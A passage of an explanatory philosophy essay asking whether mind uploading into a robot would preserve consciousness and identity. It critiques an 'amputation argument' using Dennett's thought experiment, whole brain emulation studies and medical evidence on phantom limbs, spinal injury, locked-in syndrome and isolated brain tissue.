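# Uploading a Mind to a Robot or Keeping the Original Brain: Is Moving the Software Enough?

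## Two ways to put a mind in a robot

A person could in principle come to live in a robot in two ways. In a *brain-preserving transfer*, surgeons would keep the living brain and connect it to the machine, with cameras and motors doing the work of eyes and muscles. In a *software transfer*, better known as mind uploading, engineers would scan the brain, build a program that does what the brain did, and let that program control the robot. The resulting system is called an *upload*.

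Neither operation is possible today. Philosophers discuss them because they separate a brain from the work it does, and so far the two have always occurred together. If a mind needs only that work, a program that does it should support a mind as well as the brain does, but if the living tissue matters too, the program may leave out what the person hoped to save.

In computing, hardware is the physical machine and software is the set of instructions it carries out. The same software can run on different machines. In a person, the *original hardware* is the living brain in which the mind began, and the software is the pattern by which one brain state leads to another, given what comes in through the senses. Unlike a computer, a brain does not store a program separately from its wiring, so anyone who wanted the software would have to work it out from the brain tissue rather than copy it like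 a file.

*Consciousness* here means subjective experience. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) uses the standard definition that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, to see, hear, feel or think as it does. Consciousness is different from intelligence. Chalmers argues that complete knowledge of a system's physical structure might be enough to tell whether it is alive and intelligent, but would still seem to leave open whether it experiences anything. No instrument can measure consciousness directly.

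### Keeping the brain

In the short story *Where Am I?*, the philosopher Dennett (1978) described a brain-preserving transfer. Surgeons remove the brain from the skull and keep it alive in a vat. Wherever they cut a nerve, they bridge the gap with a pair of tiny radio transceivers, one on the brain and the other on the stump of the nerve in the empty skull. The signals travel as before, but further. The surgeons say this merely stretches the nerves. They reason that shifting a brain by an inch inside the skull would not harm the mind, and that radio links simply allow a longer shift.

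To move the person into a robot, the engineers would attach the far transceivers to the robot's sensors and motors. They would also need a device to translate between nerve signals and the robot's signals. The brain could stay in its vat or travel inside the robot with its own life-support system.

The whole brain stays alive, with its memories in the same synapses (the junctions between nerve cells). The rest of the body is gone, along with its effects on the brain through the blood. Dennett's narrator, who still has his old body at this stage, can drink any amount without getting drunk because the alcohol never reaches his brain. When aspirin doesn't help his sprained wrist, he has to ask the team at the vat to give his brain codeine.

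### Replacing the brain with a program

The usual reference for software transfer is *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical study by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). They define whole brain emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as that brain did. They divide the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation.

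In the most likely version, according to the study, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. Most of the experts at the workshop behind the study thought the images would have to resolve blocks of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Image-processing software then traces the cells, finds the synapses, identifies the types of neuron and estimates how strongly each neuron affects its neighbours. A computer, which need not be inside the robot, runs the resulting model, calculating from moment to moment what each part does next. An interface turns the model's motor signals into movements of the robot and the robot's sensor readings into nerve signals for the model.

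Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a brain could be emulated from a list of its parts and the local rules by which they affect each other, without anyone understanding how the brain produces thought. But they assume that below some level of detail, finer processes make no difference to how the brain functions. If there is no such level, they concede, emulation is not feasible.

They also distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and produces an output g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule of change F, *simulates* the first if, from a matching start, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first if, in addition, F is the same as f once the states of the two systems are paired one to one, which means it produces those outputs through the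 same internal steps.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary does not mention, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the trace of the memory or report that there is none. The diary model is a simulation, so running it on a robot would not count as a software transfer in the sense that matters here.

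No emulation can be expected to match a brain exactly over long periods. Small differences grow quickly in chaotic systems, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that as few as three neurons can form such a system. They accept a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the brain might well have done.

On the face of it, a successful emulation would be a *functional duplicate* of the brain, a system whose parts have the same causal relations to each other, to inputs and to outputs as the parts of the original. Chalmers calls this a functional isomorph. He imagines one computational element for every neuron, responding to inputs as that neuron does, and further elements for whatever else in the brain turns out to matter. He assumes that this is possible and does not try to prove it. If some neurons did things that no computation can reproduce,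 no program could be a functional duplicate of a brain. No one has yet emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre. The working models of whole nervous systems are of animals such as worms and flies.

What remains of the person depends on how the transfer is done, and Chalmers describes three forms:

- In *destructive uploading* technicians freeze the brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer. A program remains, along with some slices of dead tissue.
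- In *gradual uploading* a tiny device attaches itself to a single neuron, learns to do what the neuron does and takes its place, and the process repeats until no neuron is left. Along the way the person has a brain that is partly tissue and partly machine.
- In *nondestructive uploading* a scanner records every neuron and synapse and leaves the brain unharmed. The original person gets up from the table, and there is an upload as well.

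Sandberg and Bostrom expect the destructive form to come first. They see poor prospects for scanning a living brain in enough detail, and they point out that any technology delicate enough to replace neurons one at a time could more easily be used to take a brain apart and scan it. The other two forms are of more interest in philosophy, because gradual replacement supports one of the main arguments that an upload would be conscious, and the nondestructive form raises the problem of copies most sharply.

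### Dennett's "Where Am I?"

Dennett's story includes both methods, and he tells it as if it had happened to him. The Pentagon has lodged a warhead a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma, and wants him to retrieve it. The warhead gives off radiation that damages only brain tissue, so he must leave his brain behind. Surgeons in Houston put the brain in a vat and link it to his body by radio. He names the brain Yorick and the body Hamlet.

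When he is well enough to walk, he goes to look at Yorick through the glass. He switches off the brain's transmitter and at once slumps into the arms of the technicians. As a physicalist he believes that his thoughts occur in that brain, yet he cannot bring himself to think "here I am, in the vat". In stories of brain transplants, someone whose brain moves to a new body seems to go with the brain, which suggests that he is not where his body is. But if he is where his brain is, a court that wanted to jail him for a robbery could lock up the vat in Texas while Hamlet took a boat to Rio, and he would consider himself a free man. He tries the idea that a person is wherever his point of view is, and later decides that he is in two places at once, though the longer he considers this answer, the truer and less important it seems.

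Under Tulsa the radio links fail one after another. He goes deaf, then loses his voice, the use of his right hand and his sight. When the last link breaks, he goes from being buried alive in Oklahoma to being disembodied in Houston. He panics without a pounding heart or a rush of adrenaline, and begins to have phantom sensations of his lost body. The technicians sedate him and later play him Brahms by feeding the signal straight into his auditory nerve. After most of a year asleep, he wakes with a new human body, which he calls Fortinbras.

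So far Dennett has kept his original brain, Yorick, and moved to a new body, Fortinbras, though one of flesh rather than metal. On his next visit to the vat he switches Yorick's transmitter off again, and nothing happens. The project director explains that before the first operation the team built a computer duplicate of his brain, named Hubert. They fed Hubert the same signals as Yorick for weeks, and the outputs matched throughout. Hubert is now controlling Fortinbras. A master switch transfers control between Yorick and Hubert, and when Dennett flips it in the middle of a sentence, he notices only the click.

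Dennett worries about the spare. Someone might connect it to another body, and then there would be two Dennetts with a claim to the same wife and salary. Worse, someone might leave it connected to nothing. He has the laboratory locked and carries the switch with him. Its two positions are unmarked, so he never knows whether Yorick or Hubert is in control. He tells this story to an audience and flips the switch at the end.

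A different speaker thanks God and explains that two weeks earlier the two brains had drifted slightly out of step, and the difference had grown rapidly. Ever since, he has felt everything that happened to the body but controlled none of it, and has heard his own voice say things he did not mean. He does not know whether he is Yorick or Hubert. He promises that one of the two will get another body, with a coin toss to decide which if necessary.

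The story is so persuasive partly because it takes for granted that Hubert has an inner life. One of the two voices at the lecture must belong to Hubert, and both speak like someone with an inner life. But a machine that reproduces the outputs of Dennett's brain would speak like that whether or not it felt anything. Dennett's narrator does admit that weeks of matching outputs did not prove that the team had copied the way his brain works.

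### Three separate questions

Someone who asks whether she could live on in a robot as an upload is asking whether the upload would have a body, whether it would be conscious, and whether it would be her. People tend to treat these as one question, but a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

A robot can have a body, in the ordinary sense of the word, without any sign of experience. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the circuit that larval zebrafish use to hold their position when the scene around them seems to move. The model is a simplified network in which each unit represents the average activity of a population of neurons. When its makers ran it in a physical robot, the robot kept its place in moving water by sight alone. Nothing in that result suggests that the robot experiences anything.

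Something could be conscious in exactly the way I am without being me. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin, who therefore has the same kinds of conscious states as he does. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, even if the thought of the twin's survival had comforted him beforehand. Sandberg and Bostrom list two separate criteria of success. A "mind emulation" has the kind of experiences that the original brain would have had. A "personal identity emulation" continues the original mind, so that it would be rational for the person about to be scanned to care about its future as her own. They set both criteria aside as too poorly understood to test.

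After a brain-preserving transfer, the same living brain is still at work, so there is little reason to doubt that the person is conscious and still herself, provided that a brain can sustain experience with so little of its body left. It is unclear, though, whether the robot is now her body or only a machine she operates. After a software transfer, it is also unclear whether the upload is conscious and whether it is the same person. The question about consciousness matters most, because if the upload experiences nothing, then arguably, as Chalmers says, the person no longer exists.

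## The argument from amputation

People lose arms and legs and remain conscious. A patient with a severed spinal cord may lose all feeling below the neck and still see, hear, think and remember. If consciousness can do without so much of the body, it is natural to ask whether it could do without the brain as well, provided something else took over the brain's work. The *amputation argument* turns this thought into a case for software transfer:

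1. A person who loses a limb remains conscious.
2. A person who goes on to lose every other part outside the brain also remains conscious.
3. So what carries consciousness is what the brain does.
4. A program running on other hardware can do the same.
5. So a person could lose the brain too and remain conscious, as long as its software kept running.

The last step is a *software-level amputation*. It cuts the mind off from all its biological hardware and keeps only the program.

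Parts of the argument go back to Descartes, who observed in the *Sixth Meditation* that losing a foot or an arm takes nothing away from the mind. He took this as a sign that the mind has no parts and is therefore completely different from the body, and he held that he could exist without a body. People who hope to be uploaded can accept his observation but have to reject his conclusion, because software always needs some hardware to run on.

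In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke argued from amputation that the substance of a self can change while the person stays the same. A man whose hand is cut off no longer feels its warmth or cares what happens to it, so the hand is no longer part of him, but he is still the same person. Locke also imagined a consciousness that went with a severed little finger and left the rest of the body behind, and he thought the finger would then be the person. The argument concerns who the person would be if consciousness moved to a new place, and it gives no reason to think that consciousness can move.

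*Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible*, a 2017 post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, gives a nearly complete modern version of the argument. It responds to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who had reportedly said in a talk that uploading is impossible because mind and body are too tightly bound together. The post cites patients with severed spinal cords, and ulcer patients whose surgeons cut the branch of the vagus nerve that runs to the stomach. It concludes that for every body part except the brain, somebody has lost that part and remained mentally the same person. This is a fair answer to Seth because it removes a reason for thinking that uploading could not work, but it does not show that uploading would work.

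### The debate between Lawrence and McKeown

In the published debate *Does a Mind Need a Body?* (2021), Alex McKeown argued that a mind needs a body, and David Lawrence argued that it does not, at least "in any way that we should care about".

Lawrence asks the reader to imagine losing a limb in an accident. Her experiences change, but her mind is still her mind, and it goes on having experiences by the same processes as before. He describes the body as a "conduit" that affects whatever passes through it, much as a different alloy in a circuit might weaken a signal, but the signal still arrives. He says the same of a brain in a vat that gets its input from wires and chemicals instead of eyes and ears. He also compares the mind to a chick embryo moved from one eggshell to another, which may grow into a slightly different chick but will still be a chick. He also cites the rubber hand illusion,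 in which people feel a touch on a fake hand as if it were their own, as evidence that our embodiment is malleable.

Lawrence then extends the point to uploads. Suppose nondestructive uploading produces a perfect copy of you. He calls the original you-X and the copy you-Y. Their minds are identical for an instant, then diverge because they receive different inputs. He holds that both keep having subjective experiences and that both are you. The copy's new housing affects its experience just as losing a hand would, and in his view it matters no more than that.

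But in the accident, the vat and the eggshell, whatever receives the signals or does the growing survives. The accident victim keeps her living brain, and the chick grows from the original embryo, so these are all brain-preserving cases. Uploading, by contrast, produces a new receiver, you-Y, and Lawrence assumes that it is conscious. He says that a perfect copy would have to include subjectivity, and asks us to imagine that this one does. Earlier in the debate, though, he allows that a copy might lack subjectivity and be what philosophers call a zombie, a being that functions like a person but experiences nothing.

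One of his examples does involve replacement. He says no element of an adult's body is the same as in early childhood, yet we don't think the adult has become someone new. The claim is too strong for the brain, where most nerve cells last a lifetime, although their molecules are replaced. More importantly, the body replaces living material with more of the same. The example would have to cover a change from tissue to silicon to give much support to the case for uploading.

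McKeown replies that Lawrence has conceded the main point. As a physicalist, McKeown thinks that everything that exists is physical, so every mental process must take place in something physical. Lawrence agrees that a mind needs a host of some kind. McKeown concludes that it needs a body, but acknowledges that being realised in something physical is a weaker condition than having a body. Air, for example, is physical, but nobody would call it a body. He answers that we have no authority to decide in advance what counts as a body, and that new kinds of mind may lead us to count more things as bodies. Lawrence grants that McKeown is right if any host counts as a body, but thinks the word "body" would then be too vague to be useful.

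McKeown's physicalism is a weak objection to the amputation argument, because the argument's defenders can accept that an upload would run on a physical computer. He also makes the stronger claim that perceiving the world requires both physical sensors and something to interpret their signals, and that a mind with no interface to the world therefore makes no sense. That would count against an upload with no inputs, but an upload in a robot would have cameras and microphones.

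As a fallback, Lawrence argues that there must be reasonable doubt about whether a mind needs a body, since we cannot say what a mind is or where it resides. Perhaps so, but the same ignorance gives us reason to doubt that a program would have a mind.

### What subtraction can show

If a patient is still conscious after a surgeon removes a body part, that part was not necessary for consciousness, and what remained was enough in the condition it was in. What remains after every amputation includes a living brain, which has a chemistry, a metabolism and electric fields as well as a pattern of signalling. Amputating a limb does not separate any of these from the others, so it cannot show which of them matters for consciousness.

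| Case | Living brain tissue | Brain's waking pattern of activity | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a limb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spinal cord severed at the neck | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep anaesthesia | Yes | No | As a rule, no |
| Upload | No | Yes, in a computer | The point in dispute |

Anaesthesia gives the argument some support. In Scientific American's *What Is Consciousness?* (2018), the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes a test in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure the complexity of the electrical response. Volunteers scored between 0.31 and 0.70 on the complexity index when awake and below 0.31 in deep sleep or under anaesthesia, although their brains were just as alive. Living tissue is therefore not enough for consciousness, and what the tissue is doing matters too. But this shows only that the right activity is necessary. It might not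 be enough when something other than a brain carries it out.

Step 3, that "what carries consciousness is what the brain does", blurs this difference. It could mean that the brain is the organ whose activity consciousness depends on, which the medical evidence supports. Or it could mean that anything that does what the brain does is conscious, whatever its material. The conclusion about uploads needs this second, much bolder claim. Combined with the claim that the relevant activity is computation, it gives *computational functionalism*, the view that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever runs them.

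We can put the point in terms of probability. Let E be the evidence that patients remain conscious after losing parts outside the brain. If the right software is enough for consciousness, E is what we should expect. If consciousness requires living brain tissue, E is also what we should expect, since all these patients have living brains. So

P(E | software is enough) ≈ P(E | living brain tissue is needed),

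and by Bayes' rule E leaves the odds between the two views roughly where they were. E does count heavily against the idea that consciousness needs a whole, intact living body.

Koch's position illustrates how the early premises can be true and the conclusion false. He accepts that people with severed spinal cords have as rich a mental life as before. But he helped develop integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system. The theory predicts that a simulation of a human brain on a digital computer would not be conscious, even if it spoke exactly like a person. He also describes a rival theory, the global neuronal workspace, which holds that consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information to many of its subsystems at once, and that future computers will be conscious. Koch sees no conflict between either theory and the fact that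 people survive spinal injuries with their minds intact.

Premise 2 also has a logical problem. Consciousness survives the loss of each part of the body, but that does not mean it would survive the loss of all of them together. A person can live after losing either kidney, for example, but not after losing both unless she is treated. The blog post's evidence comes from different people who lost different things. Patients with severed spinal cords still have a working vagus nerve, and the ulcer patients still had their spinal cords. A reader of *Why embodiment does not make mind copying impossible* also objected in the comments that these patients had the missing parts for years before losing them, so their brains may have kept what they had learned from them. People who never had the connections would make a better test.

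The post extends the argument to parts of the brain. People with severe damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, are clumsy but seem mentally complete, and Koch says that even people born without one have more or less normal experience. He estimates that the cerebellum contains about 69 billion neurons, four times as many as the rest of the brain. But when surgeons remove even small regions towards the back of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, patients may lose whole kinds of experience, such as seeing colour or motion. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the brain is dispensable because so many other parts are.

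Amputation is the wrong precedent because, as the defender will point out, a program would take the place of the removed cortex. A software transfer replaces all of the material and tries to preserve how the person is organised. Evidence that consciousness survives amputation, which changes that organisation but leaves the remaining tissue as it was, is not evidence that it would survive such a transfer. A closer precedent would be a patient who lost part of her cortex, received an electronic replacement and regained the experiences she had lost with it.

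The amputation argument conflates two ideas that philosophers name separately. Shapiro (2004), in *The Mind Incarnate*, calls them the multiple realizability thesis, that human minds could exist in many other kinds of brain, and the separability thesis, that the mind is a fairly independent component living in the body. Bechtel (2006), in a review also titled *The mind incarnate*, describes a long tradition of assuming both. Amputations bear on separability, whereas uploading needs multiple realizability. Shapiro argues that multiple realizability is much less obvious than most philosophers suppose, and that there is even stronger reason to give up separability.

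A person could also accept one thesis and reject the other. Koch's view allows a mind to survive without most of its body but not as a program on a digital computer. The reverse is also possible. *Three misconceptions concerning strong embodiment*, a paper in the journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, defends the thesis that the details of a person's body shape the nature of their mind, but denies that this rules out multiple realizability. On that view, a silicon mind might be possible but would need the right sort of body. So even proof that a brain can do without its body would not support premise 4, that a program can do what the brain does.

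### A parallel with a candle

A burning candle stays lit when we take it out of its holder or scrape the drips of wax off its side, so its light depends on what the flame does. A program can calculate from moment to moment how wax vapour rises from the wick, mixes with air and burns. It doesn't follow that we could blow out the candle, run the program and go on reading by its light, because the room would go dark however accurate the program was.

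The words "do the same" are ambiguous. The program goes through states that correspond to the flame's states, but it does not burn any wax. Premise 4 of the amputation argument has the same ambiguity. If it means that a program can reproduce the brain's pattern of causes and effects, we still need a reason to think that the pattern is enough for experience. If it means that a program can do everything the brain does, including producing experience, the premise assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

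Defenders of uploading will call the parallel unfair, and Chalmers explains why in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He defines the *causal topology* of a system as the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of. A property is an *organizational invariant* if any change that preserves the causal topology also preserves the property. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, and replacing one kind of causal link with another. The surgeons in Dennett's story made such a change when they replaced nerves with radio links.

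Most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground is not flying, even if its parts interact just as they did in the air. If someone gradually rebuilt a digestive system in metal while preserving its causal pattern, it would at some point stop breaking down food. Giving off candlelight is not an organizational invariant either, since it depends on the chemistry of burning. But Chalmers claims that most mental properties are organizational invariants, except those that depend partly on the outside world, such as knowledge. A person can lose knowledge by moving to a place where her belief is no longer true.

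If he is right, consciousness is more like a game of chess than like a flame. Two people can play the same game with wooden pieces or on a screen, and it is a real game either way. The defender can therefore say that the candle argument fails only because it uses a property that obviously depends on the material.

The strength of this reply depends on the mental property in question. Chalmers takes belief, learning and perception to be defined by their causal roles, so a system with the same causal topology would have them too, given suitable surroundings. He admits that conscious experience is more problematic, because having an experience means feeling a certain way rather than performing a role, so he needs a further argument for it, based on gradual replacement. Harnad (2012) disagrees in *The causal topography of cognition*, holding that a computer can simulate the causal structure of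 cognition but cannot implement it. If so, the upload would be in the same position as the simulated candle.

The defender can fairly say that the candle does not prove that an upload would feel nothing. But the candle argument has the same form as the amputation argument and reaches a false conclusion from true observations, so the amputation argument cannot rely on its form alone. Its defender must show that experience is an organizational invariant, and stories of lost limbs do not help show this because the brain's material never changes in them. In practice, anyone can also see that a simulated candle has failed to light the room, whereas an upload, like Hubert in Dennett's story, would sound conscious whether or not it felt anything.

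### Blocking signals while the brain stays in place

In step 5 of the argument, "software-level amputation" means removing everything but the software. The phrase could also describe a much more modest operation, in which software carries out the amputation. Suppose the brain stays in the skull, and surgeons attach a device to the nerves that connect it to the body. The device's software blocks all signals to and from the left arm, so the patient can no longer feel or move the arm, although it is still attached and healthy. The software could also edit the signals, for example by replacing those from the arm with readings from a robot's arm.

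A device that blocked every nerve between brain and body would test premise 2 well. One patient would lose contact with the whole body at once, so doctors would not have to combine evidence from different people. They could then restore the signals and ask her what she remembered. Dennett's narrator goes through something similar when his last radio link fails under Tulsa. Hormones and other substances would still reach the brain through the blood, so the test would be imperfect. Removing that influence too would require something like Dennett's vat.

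If the patient reported that she had been conscious throughout, her report would greatly strengthen premise 2 and the case for a brain-preserving transfer, which needs the same kind of interface. It would not strengthen premise 4, because she would have had her living brain all along and no program would have done any of its work. Blocking and restoring every nerve in her body, even for years, would not show whether an upload of her would feel anything.

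## What happens to experience when the body is cut off

The first two premises of the amputation argument are claims about living people, so medical evidence can support or undermine them. Nobody disputes premise 1, that a person who loses a limb remains conscious. Premise 2 says that she would also remain conscious after losing everything else outside the brain, but no patient has ever been in that condition. Patients have lost only some of the body or its functions, such as a limb, most bodily feeling, the automatic responses of the heart and skin, or nearly all movement. A few animal experiments and one kind of brain surgery come closer to isolating brain tissue, but in those cases it is much harder to tell whether anything is conscious.

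### Phantom limbs

People often still feel a limb after it has been amputated. It may itch, hurt or seem to move. Longo, Long and Haggard (2012), in *Mapping the Invisible Hand*, conclude that our conscious image of our body cannot depend only on signals from it. Damage to the spinal cord can have a similar effect. *"Imprisoned" in pain*, an interview study of phantom pain, describes a man with a complete spinal lesion who is paralysed from the neck down. He still feels in contact with every part of his body, and he can tell where his legs are from a painful itching.

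These reports support more than the amputation argument requires. The patient stays conscious after losing a limb and may even still experience having it. But the brain may be drawing on what it learned before the loss, so people born without a limb are a better test.

Some people born without a limb also have phantoms. Clinicians have described these phantoms for well over a century, and reviews estimate that about 10 per cent of such people have them (Funk, Brugger and Shiffrar, 2005). *Changes in Sensorimotor Cortical Activation in Children Using Prostheses and Prosthetic Simulators* cites postal surveys with figures from 8 to 18 per cent. Many researchers have doubted that these phantoms exist, and Funk and colleagues complain that some never asked about them because they were sure the phantoms didn't exist.

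*Beyond re-membering* (Brugger, Kollias and colleagues, 2000) describes the best-known case, a 44-year-old woman who was born without forearms or legs but had vivid phantoms of them. When she moved her phantom hands in a brain scanner, areas involved in planning movement became active, but the primary areas for movement and touch did not. Magnetic pulses applied to one side of her brain caused sensations in the phantom hand on the other side. The researchers concluded that the brain can represent parts of the body that never developed.

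Most people born without a limb feel no phantom, and their brains seem to differ accordingly. *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* describes the same kind of stimulation in people who had never had a hand and felt no phantom. Stimulation can make amputees with phantoms feel the missing hand move, but it produced no such movements in these people. Either their motor cortex contains no map of the hand or something strongly suppresses the map. Even when someone born without a limb does feel a phantom, this doesn't prove that the map is innate. Longo and colleagues point out that the person might have formed it by watching other people's bodies.

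Dreams also suggest that the body we experience depends on the body we have had. *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees* compares adults born without a limb with adults who lost one early in life. Those born without a limb were the least likely to have an intact body in their dreams. Among the others, those who lost the limb later had an intact body in their dreams more often.

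So a person's history affects how she experiences her body, but it doesn't seem to affect whether she is conscious. Someone who never had a hand is as conscious as anyone else, with or without a phantom. For limbs, this answers the worry that patients stay conscious only because their brains remember the missing part. The worry remains for the whole body, because nobody has ever grown up without one.

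### Emotion after spinal injury

In 1884 the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body. On this view, fear is largely the feeling of trembling and a pounding heart, so a person whose spinal cord no longer carries those signals should feel less of it. The physiologist Walter Cannon disagreed, pointing out that cats without a sympathetic nervous system, which drives many of these changes, still behaved emotionally, and that patients with spinal injuries still reported emotions.

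In *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) interviewed 25 male veterans whose spinal cords had been injured at one of five levels, from the neck to the base of the spine. He asked each man to compare his feelings during an emotional event before the injury with those during a similar event after it. All ten men with injuries in the neck or upper back reported less fear, seven of them much less. Anger declined too, and 24 of the 25 men felt less sexual excitement. Higher injuries, which cut off more of the body, generally reduced these feelings more. Only sentimentality increased, with the men weeping or feeling a lump in the throat more easily when they said goodbye to someone or watched a touching film.

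One man with a neck injury dropped a lit cigarette in bed, out of reach, while he was alone in the house. He managed to put it out and knew he could have burned to death, but he said he had not felt afraid. Another said he was afraid before hard exams, but without the shakiness and hollow stomach he used to have. Both men could still recognise a threat, though they seemed to have lost the bodily side of fear.

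Hohmann was a paraplegic himself, which affects how far we can trust his results. Some of the same men had told an earlier interviewer of few changes. When Hohmann asked about the contradiction, they told him he was one of them and would understand. They may well have been more honest with him. But he did all the interviews himself, and his years of work with such patients had already led him to expect a decline.

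In *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings* (1991), Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues repeated the study with 37 patients and a stricter method. Trained assistants did the interviews after a briefing that presented both kinds of theory as equally valid. The researchers gave patients a list of statements about each experience and counted how many applied, instead of asking for an overall comparison. Some statements were about the body, such as having shaky hands, and others were about thoughts and impulses, such as feeling no control over the situation.

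Twenty-three patients could recall two comparable frights, one from before the injury and one from after. Their average score for the mental side of fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while their score for the bodily side was 7.6 both times. Among the 32 who could recall two comparable bouts of anger, the mental score rose slightly, but chance could easily explain the rise. The patients themselves also rated how five emotions had changed. Average ratings showed stronger emotion after the injury on 18 of the 20 scales, and on 16 of the 20 among the 14 patients with neck injuries. Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher had reached a similar view in 1988, after finding that people with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions.

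The later study is the better evidence on whether spinal injury dulls emotion overall, although it too relies on memories that were often several years old. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the brain received no feedback from the body, because its patients still received some. On average, they reported as many bodily signs of fear as before their injuries. Some feedback bypasses the spinal cord, through the vagus nerve and the blood. Even Hohmann's most severely injured patients still had some working connections in the cord, because a complete break that high would have stopped their breathing.

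Pure autonomic failure is a rare disease, usually beginning in middle age or later, in which the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate. Patients can still walk and feel touch, but a fright no longer makes their hearts race. In 2001 Critchley, Mathias and Dolan compared such patients with healthy people in a brain scanner. They found differences in brain areas that track the body's state, and subtle impairments in the patients' emotional responses.

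All these patients were conscious, whichever study of spinal injury is right, and that is the whole of premise 2. The disagreement between the studies matters more to someone deciding whether to be moved into a robot. If Hohmann was even partly right, that person might wake up conscious and find that danger no longer frightened them much, unless the engineers had found some replacement for a pounding heart.

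### Locked-in syndrome

Spinal injuries cut off both movement and feeling below the injury. Locked-in syndrome takes away movement in almost the whole body. The usual cause is a stroke at the front of the pons, part of the brainstem at the base of the brain. In the classic form, the patient cannot speak or move her limbs, but she is conscious and can communicate by blinking or moving her eyes up and down.

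For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied, and 65 gave enough information for the analysis. These 65 patients had been locked in for a median of eight years. They rated their well-being from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period of their lives before the stroke. Forty-seven (72 per cent) gave a rating of zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 were very unhappy, with a median of −4.

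The unhappiest patients may not have replied. Those who did often needed a carer's help with the questionnaire, which may have made them less willing to complain. Many were also no longer completely locked in, since 70 per cent had recovered some movement in their limbs and 55 per cent some speech. Patients who had been locked in longer tended to be happier, perhaps because they had adapted, but Bruno and colleagues point out that unhappy patients may have died sooner. 58 per cent said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, although only four of the 59 who answered the question wished for euthanasia.

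Other research makes it less likely that the happy majority was a fluke. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study that followed 39 locked-in patients from 2007 to 2013. Nearly three quarters reported that their quality of life had stayed the same or improved, and their initial level of disability did not predict how they felt at the end. A review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, also concludes that patients rate their lives more highly than carers and relatives assume.

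Premise 2 relies on the fact that locked-in patients can understand and answer questions, whether or not they are happy. This shows that consciousness does not depend on being able to act with the body. But these patients usually keep much of their bodily feeling, including pain, and their heart, lungs and glands go on working. Doctors also know that they are conscious only because they can still communicate in some way. In total locked-in syndrome even the eyes stop moving, and the patient can no longer tell anyone that she is conscious. The more completely an injury cuts the brain off from the body, the less we can learn from the patient about what it is like.

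### Brain tissue on its own

In 2020 the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", streams of experience that receive no sensory input and cannot be expressed in behaviour. One of their examples was a brain kept functioning outside its body.

The year before, Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues at Yale had taken brains from pigs killed for food and, four hours after death, pumped an oxygen-carrying fluid through the blood vessels for six hours. Cells took up oxygen and glucose again, and neurons in tissue samples could still fire. But the researchers recorded none of the organised activity across the brain that goes with consciousness. The fluid contained a drug that suppresses the firing of neurons, so we can't know from this experiment whether the brains would have become active without it.

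In 2023 a team at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas separated the brain's blood supply from the body's in living, anaesthetised pigs. A computer-controlled pump regulated the pressure and oxygen of the brain's blood supply, and the brain's electrical activity stayed much the same for up to five hours. This is good evidence that a machine can replace the heart and lungs in supplying the brain for a few hours. Because the pigs were anaesthetised, the experiment doesn't show that a brain on such a pump has experiences.

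Bayne, Seth and Massimini's other examples included people who have had a hemispherotomy, a treatment for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the connections between the diseased half of the cortex and the rest of the brain. They leave the tissue in the skull, where blood still flows through it. When a child wakes up from the operation, the healthy half allows her to say how she feels. The other half has lost almost all contact with the senses and muscles, and nobody can ask it anything.

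Brain scans have not clearly shown whether a surgically isolated half of the brain is conscious. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found coordinated networks of activity in the isolated half of two children's brains. A computer classifier grouped the pattern with those of patients in a minimally conscious state. A later study of more patients found the same networks preserved, including one that is active in daydreaming, and raised the possibility that the isolated half is an "island of awareness". But such networks can also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

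Colombo, with Bayne, Seth, Massimini and others, therefore turned to the brain's electrical activity. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, used recordings from ten awake children, made before the operation and between about seven months and three years after it. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of the brain in three. The researchers measured how the power P of the signal falls as its frequency f rises, which it does roughly according to

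P(f) ∝ f^a,

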